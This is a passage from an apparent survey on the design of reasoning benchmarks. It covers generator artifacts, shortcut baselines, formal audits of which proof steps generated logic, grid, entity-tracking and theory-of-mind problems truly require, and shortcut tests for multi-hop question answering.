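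Lyapunov functions can leak in less obvious ways. Take V = x² + y². If the system always moves straight downhill on V, its equations of motion are −2x and −2y, and a solver can recover V by integrating them. The generator therefore adds sideways motion, which leaves V unchanged. The sideways direction here is (−y, x). A programmer might scale it to length one, but this means dividing by √(x² + y²), which puts V into the problem. With more complicated functions, the division reveals only how steep V is, which is still a shortcut. Alfarano and colleagues chose their sideways directions so that this term never appears.

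Their second warning is that sampling solutions skews the selection of problems. A model trained on backward-generated polynomial systems solved practically all new systems of the same kind, where a system counted as solved if any of 50 candidate answers was right. It solved 73% of forward-generated systems and 35% of the problems in a related forward-generated task, finding barrier functions, which meet a slightly weaker condition. Alfarano and colleagues point out that a model would score close to zero on forward-generated systems if it had only learned to run the generator in reverse. This is a good argument that the model learned more than reversal, though reversal may still have helped it on the backward-generated systems.

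Adding 300 forward-generated barrier problems to a million training examples raised the model's score from 35% to 89%. The model probably already had most of the ability and needed to see what such problems and answers look like, since 300 examples are unlikely to teach a new skill. If so, the first cross-test understated what it could do. The improved model also found valid Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of random polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 0.7% for a standard solver. No solution was planted in these systems, and many may have no Lyapunov function.

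A few forward examples don't always help this much. In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find first integrals, quantities that stay constant as a system moves. They generated training problems backward from solutions made to resemble those of one family of systems, and the model solved 28.4% of forward-generated problems from that family. Mixing in 7,000 forward examples, equal to 2% of the training data, raised this only to 35.4%. Solutions in this family often contain dozens of operators.

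### Shortcut baselines

A shortcut baseline needs only the test itself, whereas cross-tests also require a second generator. In a shortcut baseline, a simple classifier predicts each problem's answer from a few surface counts. If it does better than guessing, the counts contain information about the answer.

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, September 2026) reports such a baseline. The benchmark uses Petri nets, which model a system as places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. A transition can fire when its input places hold enough tokens, and firing removes those tokens and adds others elsewhere. One question is whether the net can reach a deadlock, a state in which no transition can fire. Another is whether the net is bounded, meaning that the number of tokens has a limit. For most question types, the generator fixes the answer first and then adds more structure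 without changing it.

The classifier's inputs were totals such as the number of places, transitions, arrows and starting tokens, with no information about how the parts connect. Koussios and colleagues fitted a separate linear model for each of six question types and tested it on held-out questions. Accuracy ranged from 4.83 points below a trivial guess (deadlock) to 4.00 points above it (whether a given transition can ever fire). Each yes-or-no type has 600 questions, so chance alone typically moves a score by about two points, and the 4-point gain is at the edge of what chance can explain.

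This result makes it unlikely that a model could do well by adding up these particular totals, which is all that Koussios and colleagues claim. A linear model can miss a clue that depends on a combination of counts, and it can't use a feature it isn't given. For the deadlock questions, the generator builds nets around shared resources that can run out or around cycles that can run forever. A solver that recognised which design a net used might guess the answer without working out how the net behaves.

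Other benchmarks show how much the choice of classifier matters. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied one classifier with six surface features to many older tests. It reports AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a test of spotting false answers, but only 0.525 on BoolQ and 0.509 on PIQA. On MedHallu, which pairs real medical conclusions with false ones written by a language model, the AUC was 0.710 with word count alone and 0.821 with all six features. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the six features were less predictive than a model that reads the whole second sentence.

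*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends stronger classifiers. It fits a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a language model to questions about images, with the images removed. The two models flag largely different questions as guessable. The paper warns that a null result gives only a lower bound on the clues that a model could learn.

### General models that meet a generator for the first time

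BERT could learn that 80 rules usually means "true" from hundreds of thousands of labelled puzzles. Shortcut baselines also learn from labelled examples. A general model given a new generator's puzzles has no such examples. It could still infer from logic that more rules make a conclusion more likely, but it would have no data on how well the number of rules predicts the answer. There is little direct evidence that general models exploit generator artifacts without labelled examples, and some evidence that they don't.

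SAT is a good test because the number of clauses is a strong clue to the answer. Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses almost always have a solution, and those with many almost never do. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave random formulas to a range of general models. Most answered "satisfiable" regardless of the number of clauses, so they weren't using this easy clue. This preference gives a near-perfect score on formulas with few clauses and a score near zero on those with many. Only GPT-5's answers roughly followed the clause count, which could mean that it used the clue or that it solved the formulas. On pairs of formulas that differed by a single edit, where the count hardly helps, GPT-5 got both right 79% of the time with 25 variables. It was the strongest model in the study but is now more than a year old.

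Koussios and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its internal reasoning switched off. Its score on a quarter of PetriBench fell from 54.3% to 25.7%, about the level of random guessing, even though it could still write out its steps. If the model could spot useful clues at a glance, it should have kept some of its advantage. The result doesn't rule out shortcuts that the model finds while reasoning. Fixed preferences for particular answers appear on PetriBench too. Most models did much better on boundedness questions when the answer was "no", and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored exactly 50.0% on the hard ones at all three reasoning settings, as it would by always giving the same answer.

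General models have their own shortcuts, which come from their training data. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known puzzles from the internet to make them trivial. All the models it tested did significantly worse on the trivial versions than on the originals, mostly because they recalled the original text. Purely generated problems about imaginary nets or meaningless adjectives give them less to recall.

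A general model is in BERT's position if its developer has trained it on problems from the same generator. Asking for a proof instead of a yes-or-no answer then removes the reward for guessing. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training*, trained small Llama models on ProofWriter problems and gave credit only for entirely correct proofs. A three-billion-parameter model improved from almost 0% to 93.5%, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, given only a few examples in its prompt, reached 79.6%. Training on generated problems can therefore teach a model to write valid proofs, which is more than BERT's results suggested. But the training and test problems both came from ProofWriter, so the 93.5% doesn't measure how well the model would do on problems from a different generator.

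## Formal audits of what generated problems require

Cross-tests and shortcut baselines evaluate a generator by training models or classifiers on its problems. When the English problems have underlying formulas, a program can also examine the problems directly and determine what every solution must contain. Juran and colleagues did this analysis on eight datasets in November 2026 without a language model.

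### What all proofs of a problem share

They count rule applications, each consisting of one inference rule, the statements it uses and the statement it produces. A proof is a set of rule applications that leads from the premises to the goal. A step is mandatory if every proof contains it. To find the mandatory steps, the program takes any one proof, forbids one of its steps, and derives everything it still can. If it can no longer reach the goal, that step is mandatory. The program repeats this for each step of the proof. It can ignore all other steps, since a step missing from one proof can't be in all of them.

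Two related measures are the shortest proof, which has the fewest rule applications, and the minimal premise set, a group of premises that determines the answer but no longer does if any premise is removed. Finding a minimal premise set does not require a list of inference rules, because a solver only has to check whether the premises determine the answer.

Juran and colleagues use a chain of implications to show how the measures differ. The premises are *a*, "if *a* then *b*", "if *b* then *c*", and so on up to "if *e* then *f*", and the goal is *f*. The planted proof applies modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B) five times. If that is the only rule, all five steps are mandatory.

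Hypothetical syllogism turns "if *a* then *b*" and "if *b* then *c*" into "if *a* then *c*". If a solver can also use this rule, even two implications allow two proofs of *c* from *a*. One derives *b* and then *c*, while the other merges the implications and applies the result to *a*. The two proofs share no step. In the full chain, a solver can combine neighbouring premises in any order, so there are 42 minimal proofs, one for each way to bracket a row of six items. Each has five steps and uses all six premises, but no step occurs in all 42. Adding the rule therefore reduces the certified depth from five to zero, although the problem is unchanged.

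Under the same rule, a solver of the puzzle about Charlie could merge "blue people are kind" and "kind people are young" into "blue people are young", so only the last of the three planted steps would be required.

A problem with a certified depth of zero can still be hard. The chain takes five steps and all six premises to solve. A problem with two completely separate ten-step proofs has no mandatory steps but takes at least ten to solve. Juran and colleagues therefore sort problems without mandatory steps into four groups. In the first, the goal is already among the premises. In the second, one step is enough, and more than one rule can supply it. The third group is re-routed problems, such as the chain, which have several longer proofs that use the same premises. The fourth is over-determined problems, which have more than one minimal premise set, so a solver can ignore some of the relevant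 information and still prove the answer.

### Stated depth and required steps

The audit covers ProofWriter and FLD×2, a collection of generated deduction problems designed to train language models. It also covers the logic grid puzzles that Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated to test models in *ZebraLogic*, and Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacked blocks. For Blocksworld, the mandatory steps are actions that every successful plan includes. For example, if block C sits on block A and A has to move, every plan must lift C off A.

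| Dataset | Stated depth | Shortest proof or plan | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | none | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Blocksworld | none | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

The figures for proofs and steps are averages. ProofWriter's stated depth holds up well, partly because of how Tafjord and colleagues set the label. They kept the problems small enough to list every proof and labeled each problem with the depth of its shallowest one. This rules out a shallower proof but doesn't by itself make the steps mandatory, so the average of 4.74 mandatory steps is a separate finding. ProofWriter's weakness is that 85–90% of the facts in its problems are never used.

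In FLD×2, problems with a stated depth of 5 have an average of 2.08 mandatory steps, meaning steps that every proof must take. The difference has three causes. FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a step and the audit doesn't, which lowers the depth to 4.35. About half of the problems also have a proof shorter than the planted one, which lowers the average to 3.08. The remaining difference of about one step arises because different proofs of the same problem take different routes. Raising the depth setting from 1 to 5 makes problems longer but adds only about one mandatory step, with the average rising from 0.84 at depth 1 to 1.20 at depth 3 and 2.08 at depth 5.

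These figures leave out 35% of the depth-5 problems because the audit's rules can't derive their answers. Solving many of them requires assuming something for the sake of argument, so they may demand more than the rest.

Blocksworld has much less slack. Of the actions in a shortest plan, 84% occur in every plan, and 53% of the instances have only one shortest plan. Planting a proof in the usual way can also give roughly the right depth, though the method doesn't guarantee it. When Juran and colleagues planted proofs this way in their own version of propositional logic, the shortest proofs averaged 8.98 steps, of which 7.86 were mandatory.

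### Grid puzzles with several routes to a cell

A ZebraLogic puzzle describes a row of houses and asks who lives in each, what they drink, and so on. Lin and colleagues' generator fills in a random solution grid, lists clues that are true of it, and removes clues at random as long as the solution stays unique. The full solution therefore depends on every remaining clue. Juran and colleagues confirmed this for the puzzles they checked, but found that 71% of the individual cells they analysed have no mandatory step.

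One of the puzzles from Lin and colleagues has three houses and six clues. Three of the clues are enough to place Eric: he drinks milk, the milk drinker is not in the second house, and the person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. The third clue rules out the first house for milk, since nobody lives to the left of it. A solver can then place milk in the third house by elimination and put Eric there, or conclude that Eric is in neither the first house nor the second and then place him in the third by elimination. Both routes use the same clues, but they share only the step that rules out the first house for milk.

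In 33% of the cells, the routes use the same clues, but no step is common to all of them. These cells are re-routed, and only 6% are over-determined. Most of the remaining cells without a mandatory step take a single step. The audit covers only cells that a solver can fill by direct inference, without trying out cases. For 46% of them, the program hit its limit before listing every proof.

The consequence depends on how a tester scores the puzzles. A model can get a cell right while ignoring most of the clues, so accuracy on cells is weak evidence that it combined them. But the main measure Lin and colleagues use counts a puzzle as solved only if the whole grid is right. A model that ignored a clue would have to guess among several grids that fit the others.

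### Premises that a proof cites but doesn't need

In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the ProverQA benchmark by working backward from the goal with a theorem prover, which they say ensures that each fact and rule contributes directly to the reasoning. Easy problems have one or two reasoning steps, medium ones three to five, and hard ones six to nine.

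Juran and colleagues report that the premises cited in these reasoning chains are always sufficient, but that a smaller set also gives the answer in 8% of easy problems, 30% of medium ones and 54% of hard ones. This could happen, for example, when a rule has "or" in its condition. If anyone who sings or dances counts as a performer, a chain that proves both proves more than necessary. The prover guarantees that each chain is valid, but not that the answer requires all of it. The labels overstate difficulty most often for the problems labeled hard.

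Redundancy in a benchmark is not a flaw if it is documented. LogicGraph, a collection of problems with many solution paths, is supposed to list every minimal proof. Juran and colleagues completed their own search on all the small and medium problems and a quarter of the large ones, and found no missing proofs in those problems. None of the large problems has a premise that every proof uses.

### Boxes and the last mention of an object

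*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) gives a model a text that describes the contents of seven boxes and up to 12 operations that put in, remove or move objects. The model then has to say what one of the boxes contains. Kim and Schuster designed the task to avoid a problem with an older dataset about beakers of coloured liquid. Most of those beakers ended up unchanged or empty, and an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" revealed the result by itself. They found that only 12.4% of the cases in that dataset tested whether a model could follow changes. They left out any operation that empties a box from their own task, so that no single phrase would reveal the answer.

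A reader can still solve their basic version with a simple rule, which is to look up the last sentence that mentions each object. Suppose the book is in Box 1, the apple in Box 2 and the brain in Box 4. Someone moves the book into Box 2, puts a bell into Box 4, and moves the bell and the brain into Box 5. The last mention of each object places the apple and the book in Box 2, and the bell and the brain in Box 5. Juran and colleagues found that this rule gives the right answer every time, however many operations there are.

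Kim and Schuster treat the number of operations that affect a box as a measure of difficulty, because a solver has to combine them all in order. But later operations often cancel earlier ones. When five or more operations affect a box, its final contents depend on only some of them in 94% of cases.

Kim and Schuster also made a harder version in which an instruction can move a box's contents without naming them. If the last instruction above were to move the contents of Box 4 to Box 5, going by the last mention of the bell would wrongly place it in Box 4. In this version the rule is right 82% of the time after one operation and 54% of the time after five or more, so a solver has to keep track of what each box contains.

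Some evidence suggests that models take advantage of the basic version. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity, and applied them to CodeLlama-13B just before it named the contents of a box. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes predicted whether each was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. They predicted which of the seven boxes an object was in less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. The model seems to gather the information it needs once it sees the question, without keeping a running record of all the boxes. Tang and colleagues suspect it does this because the operations name the objects they move. This fits the last-mention rule but doesn't prove that the model follows it.

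### How far the results depend on the rules

These counts might seem to reflect the auditors' rules more than the problems. The chain has five mandatory steps if the rules exclude hypothetical syllogism and none if they include it, and nobody knows which rules, if any, a language model follows.

Juran and colleagues reply with a short proof that adding rules can make a mandatory step optional, but not the reverse. A mandatory step is one that appears in every proof. A new rule leaves all the old proofs valid and may add others, so it can shorten the list of mandatory steps but never add to it. The steps that are optional in FLD×2 therefore remain optional for any reasoner who has at least the rules in the audit.

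FLD×2's own model proofs use hypothetical syllogism as a single step, which counters the objection that those rules are too generous. When Juran and colleagues repeated the audit with FLD×2's rules, the average over all depths was 0.95 mandatory steps, compared with 0.98 before. Adding contraposition (from "if A then B", infer "if not B then not A") lowered the depth-5 average from 2.08 to 1.37. The objection doesn't apply to the ProverQA result, because minimal premise sets don't depend on inference rules.

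Findings that steps are mandatory are less secure. The figure of 4.74 for ProofWriter applies to a reasoner who only applies rules to established facts, and someone who merged rules first could avoid some of those steps, as with Charlie. The gap between ProofWriter and FLD×2 comes partly from the different rules in the two audits, so 4.74 and 2.08 are not directly comparable. Rankings within a set of problems are more reliable. When Juran and colleagues added rules that take two steps at once, the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but the order of the problems stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.83).

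### Building problems that keep their steps

Juran and colleagues also wrote a generator, ProofPlant, that produces problems in which every planned step is mandatory. It builds a proof backward from the goal, one rule at a time, and never completes a pattern listed in its catalogue of known shortcuts. Each entry is a small pattern of steps that a solver could bypass regardless of the statements in it. One example is a modus ponens that relies on a fact produced by another modus ponens, since a solver could use hypothetical syllogism instead of deriving that fact. ProofPlant then fills in names, adds distractors and checks the finished problem in full. If it finds a shortcut missing from the catalogue, it discards the problem and adds the general pattern.

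One of its problems asks whether Kenji is calm, given these premises:

- Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then Tara not drinking tea means that Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired.

Grace isn't busy, so Tara doesn't drink tea. Jonas studies law, so if Tara doesn't drink tea, Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired. Tara doesn't drink tea, so Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired. It follows that Nora is unhappy, so Kenji is calm. This proof takes five steps and is the only minimal proof under the stated rules.

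A simpler method would be to plant proofs in the usual way and keep only the problems that require every planned step. With eight steps, about half of the problems pass. With 30 steps, only 5% pass in propositional logic and 15% in a simple logic of "all" and "no" statements. Removing distractors doesn't help when the planted premises alone allow a shortcut, as they do in the chain.

Filtering is still practical at 30 steps, taking 0.27 seconds per accepted problem in propositional logic compared with 0.06 for ProofPlant. But the pass rate falls as problems grow. If it kept falling at the rate seen between eight and 30 steps, about one problem in 500 would pass at 60 steps, where ProofPlant still meets at least 99% of requests. Much of the improvement comes from building backward and retrying, and the catalogue mainly makes this faster. Without the catalogue, the method met 56% of the 30-step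 propositional requests within eight attempts and 98% within 64.

Each problem comes with a certificate that contains the proof and a list of its mandatory steps and premises. A checking program that shares no code with the generator verifies each step, then forbids the steps one at a time to see whether the goal becomes unreachable. Juran and colleagues tested the program by tampering with 540 certificates in several ways, and it caught every change that made a certificate wrong.

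The certificate applies to the formulas and doesn't show that the English sentences express them clearly. The method also limits what a test can contain. If hypothetical syllogism is among the rules, ProofPlant never produces a plain chain of modus ponens steps, so a designer who wants to test such chains has to leave hypothetical syllogism out. Certified problems can also have generator artifacts. In a training experiment by Juran and colleagues, selecting for mandatory steps strengthened the link between the word "not" and the label, and they had to balance the data to remove it.

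### Nested beliefs

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. The usual measure of difficulty is the number of beliefs nested in the question. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is a fourth-order question. But if all four watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines the answer, and a reader can ignore the nesting.

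You et al. measure what they call the effective order of a question about nested beliefs. They break the question into parts, such as what Amy thinks and what Amy thinks Ben thinks, find the latest event that settles each part, and count the different events. Suppose Amy and Ben both see the cake go into the fridge, and Ben leaves before Amy sees it move to the table. Amy's own belief comes from seeing the cake move, and her belief about Ben's comes from seeing it go into the fridge, so a question about what Amy thinks Ben thinks has an effective order of two. If Ben had stayed to watch with her, it would be one.

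An audit of the highest-order questions in three benchmarks used the generators' event logs. Only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi, 6.6% of the second-order location questions in ExploreToM, and three of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM reach their full order. Most of the loss in Hi-ToM occurs because people witness the same event. In other cases, someone misses an event that doesn't involve the object, or a single statement tells the reader about several beliefs at once. For 85% of the fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a less nested question or the object's real location.

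Their remedy, a new benchmark called HopToM, resembles ProofPlant in that they decided who sees what and which questions to ask before writing the stories. It has 1,000 questions certified to require reasoning at their full order, from first to fifth, and 800 controls that a shallower reading might solve. Four recent models, asked to answer directly, averaged 73.5% on certified first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. With extended reasoning, they averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions about the prose versions of the stories. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from answering without working through the story.

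Twenty people, who couldn't reread the stories, got 6.7% of certified fourth-order questions right but 41.7% of the fourth-order controls. This suggests that collapsed questions can make people look much better at nested reasoning than they are. The evidence for the leading models is weaker because only GPT-6 Sol showed a similar gap, which was smaller, and the other three did badly on both kinds of question.

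Solvers can still use shortcuts on questions with full effective order. In the fridge example, Ben himself thinks the cake is there, so a solver who forgets about Amy still gives the right answer. You and colleagues separated certified questions with such coincidences from those without. Gemma 4 31B got 64% of the questions with coincidences right and Qwen3-32B got 56%, but both got only about 10% of the others right. In the certified stories, more deeply nested beliefs also depend on earlier events, so a model that simply names an early location may be right about the deepest belief. You and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why two of the models did slightly better on fifth-order questions than on fourth-order ones.

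## Removing hops, facts and familiar names from multi-hop questions

Questions about Wikipedia articles lack the underlying formulas that the audits of logic puzzles depend on, so researchers change the material or the model and check whether the model can still answer. They delete a passage, use a model that can't combine passages, add a false chain of facts, or replace real names with invented ones.

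### Models that read one sentence at a time

HotpotQA, a 2018 collection of 113,000 questions, was an early target of these tests. Crowd workers read two Wikipedia articles and wrote a question that needs facts from both. A program then added eight similarly worded articles as distractors. In WikiHop, also from 2018, the solver gets an entity, a relation and several documents, and picks the related entity from a list of candidates.

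Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model that scores each sentence separately, so it can't use a fact from one sentence when scoring another. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with about 6% for random picking. One HotpotQA question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended chain leads from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find that sentence by matching words. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate how many questions such a model could answer.

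A second model saw no documents and chose among WikiHop's candidates from the question alone. It scored 59.7%, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. The candidate list narrows down the answer considerably. For one question about a person's employer, only one candidate is an organisation. Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. The model without documents scored 68.0%, and two models with documents scored 68.8% and 70.0%. The wrong options were random entities, which are easy to eliminate, but the models' scores stayed close even when more were added.

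HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote their questions without seeing the distractor articles, so they couldn't know whether a question would still require both source articles once the distractors were added. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) read 50 of the questions that link two articles through a shared entity and found a shortcut in 26. One of these asks what a football organisation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Only one article mentions such a vote, so a reader can answer without knowing who the father is.

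Researchers added decoy articles to stop models from finding the answer by matching keywords alone. A program copies the article that contains the answer, changes details such as "World's Best Goalkeeper" to "World's Best Defender", and swaps the names so that the copy is about someone else. The original answer is still correct, but matching keywords leads to two answers. A strong model of the time gave exactly the right answer to 42.3% of the original questions and 26.7% of those with decoys.

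Training on decoys raised the second figure to 37.7%. The model may have learned to connect the facts or to recognise decoys. Jiang and Bansal noticed that a decoy's title would appear nowhere else in the text, a generator artifact, so they added another article with the same title. Models trained without this precaution did equally well on the corrected test, so they probably hadn't used this artifact.

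### Filtering out the shortcuts in MuSiQue

MuSiQue joins single-fact questions, as in the example about Namibia's first president, so its designers could test each hop before using it. Trivedi and colleagues gave trained models the second question with the first answer blanked out ("Who succeeded ___?"), along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. They discarded the question if the models could usually answer it, and kept only 26.5% of these later-hop questions. They kept the first question in a pair only if models couldn't answer it without its paragraph, and 74.5% passed. The distractors in the finished test support other questions in the collection, so a solver can't pick out the useful paragraphs by their general character.

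The table compares the resulting dataset with HotpotQA. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Trivedi and colleagues trained the models on equally large samples of both datasets.

| Who answers | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Best model with all paragraphs | 74.9 | 49.8 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
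| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 3.4 |

The single-paragraph model scores about 33 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. The best model's score also drops by 25 points, so much of the single-paragraph model's drop could come from MuSiQue being harder in general. The single-paragraph model gets 87% of the best model's score on HotpotQA, but 64% on MuSiQue.

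Without the filters for first and later questions, the single-paragraph model scored 59.2. Trivedi and colleagues also made sure that no single-fact question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training set appeared in the test set, and this had an even larger effect. With an ordinary random split, the single-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that was not given the question scored 69.5, presumably because many of the paragraphs and answers had appeared in its training data.

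A model that answers the sub-questions one after another scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. This decline fits the earlier argument about *p*^*k*, in which errors accumulate over the hops. A model that reads everything and answers at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. A solver that mostly relied on the last hop would show the same flat pattern, although questions with different numbers of hops may also differ in other ways.

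Deleting passages is a more direct test. Trivedi and colleagues removed supporting paragraphs to estimate how high a strong model could score without connecting any facts. The estimate was 68.8 on HotpotQA, where the model's full score was 74.9, and 37.8 on MuSiQue, where its full score was 47.3. So even on MuSiQue, the model could have gotten up to four fifths of its score without connecting facts.

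A stricter version of the test also asks each question with the answer to one hop missing from the paragraphs, which makes it unanswerable. A model gets credit only if it correctly judges which version of the question is answerable and answers that one. Under this rule, the single-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. Guessing from the last hop doesn't help much, because the missing fact may belong to an earlier hop.

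### False chains for general models

Like BERT on the SimpleLogic puzzles, all these models had trained on the dataset they were tested on. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested general language models, including GPT-4, that had no such training. They found that these models tended to ignore misleading keywords, so they built decoys that form a complete chain.

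One HotpotQA question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs hockey team played its home games. Bhuiya and colleagues changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs to match. In the first, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, that arena holds 4,500 people. Neither contradicts the real paragraphs, which place the home games in an arena with 3,677 seats. The false paragraphs replace two ordinary distractors, so the text doesn't get longer.

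With such chains present, F1 fell by up to 45% relative to the original score. People in a small study had no difficulty finding the right answer. But a model that answers 4,500 may have combined two facts successfully and overlooked the word "home", or it may have skipped the first hop and picked the wrong one of two seating figures. The drop shows that the models miss details in the question, which is a weakness, but it doesn't show that they can't do two hops.

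Asking the sub-questions separately has a similar limit. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) added a further step to older two-hop questions, such as finding the date one week after the birth of Louis XIV's father, so that a model couldn't copy the answer from the text. GPT-4 answered every part correctly in only 38.7% of cases. When a model gets the final answer right but a sub-answer wrong, it may have used a shortcut, or it may have misread a sub-question that it handled correctly as part of the longer question.

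### Combining remembered facts without writing the steps

A model can also skip a hop by remembering the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete sentences, including one that calls for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But many web pages mention both the actress and the United States, so a model could produce the country by association, or guess it because it is a common answer.

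Yang and colleagues built their dataset, SOCRATES, to remove both possibilities as far as they could. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document, which left 7,232 questions. For each model, they then excluded questions that it could answer even with the person left out ("In the year the person was born, ..."). They also excluded responses that contained the intermediate fact, and counted only questions for which the model could recall both single facts.

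Of 41 models, the best two were Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 8.4% and GPT-4o with 7.6%. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its steps. Scores without written steps were about three times as high on a similar dataset that didn't have these exclusions.

Accuracy depends heavily on the type of intermediate fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6% right and GPT-4o 84.5% when it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but they got 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. The filter removed most of the country questions, and 6,975 of the 7,232 questions left in the full set go through a year, so the overall score of about 8% mainly reflects performance on year questions. The country scores come from at most 166 questions, 123 of them about anthems. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may do better with countries because facts about a country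 often appear together in training text.

Most developers keep their training data private, so the filter can't guarantee that a model never saw the two entities together. The data for OLMo 7B, a small open model, is public. At various points in its training, OLMo knew both facts for 110 of the questions and wasn't likely to be guessing the answers. It combined the facts successfully in 13 cases. In 12 of those, it learned the single facts before it could answer the combined question, and the starting entity and the answer had never appeared together in its training text. These cases are few, but they are good evidence that association isn't always the explanation.

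Newer models can combine more facts if the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with their written reasoning switched off. The questions follow chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, as in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" In one condition, the prompt states the facts under invented names and mixes in 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so models can't pick out the right chain from memory or by the type of answer. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron still got at least 94% right with up to three hops.

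Kimi's accuracy fell quickly beyond three hops, from 99% with three to 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. If each hop failed independently at a constant rate, 99% with three hops would imply about 98% with six. The steep drop looks more like a limit on how many steps the model can carry out before it has to answer.

The same three models did much worse from memory. They correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew each individual fact. The two-hop scores are well above the SOCRATES average, but the exclusions were also looser. Detkov and colleagues dropped chains that a direct link in Wikidata would shorten, and chains in which one entity's name gives away a later one. They didn't search training text for pages that mention both ends of a chain, so some of the correct answers could come from association.

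Models may fail here because they can retrieve the intermediate fact internally but often don't use it in their later layers, according to evidence summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that the accumulated words of a question can also prompt a model to recall a later fact without first recalling the earlier one. If so, a correct answer is hard to interpret, because it may come partly from composition and partly from association.

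The number of hops is a poor guide to difficulty across tasks. All three models in the comparison answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. Given a list of connections among 50 to 60 nodes, the same models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given node, but could name a node exactly two hops away only 9–40% of the time. Finding a node exactly two hops away also requires ruling out the given node's direct neighbours, of which there are about three.

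### The same world under other names

In Detkov and colleagues' test, familiar names helped even when the prompt contained every fact. On six-hop questions, the three models scored 36–71% with real names and 4–29% with invented ones. Familiarity also makes older tests easier to answer without their documents. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26 F1 on MuSiQue without any documents, compared with 4.6 for the question-only model of 2022.

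To measure how much such knowledge contributes, Gu and colleagues built two collections of 6,290 documents with the same facts and sentence structure. One uses the real names of people and places, and the other replaces them with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, becomes Caleb Ardent. The new names keep the relations between the old ones, so if the city of Vancouver becomes Metronis, its namesake George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis. They then wrote 1,200 multi-hop questions for both collections. The knowledge advantage gap is a model's score with the real names minus its score with the invented ones.

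Without documents, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored about 20 F1 on the real questions and almost nothing on the invented ones, a gap of about 20 points. A single search of the documents raised both models' scores on both sets of questions but widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was smaller than without documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini.

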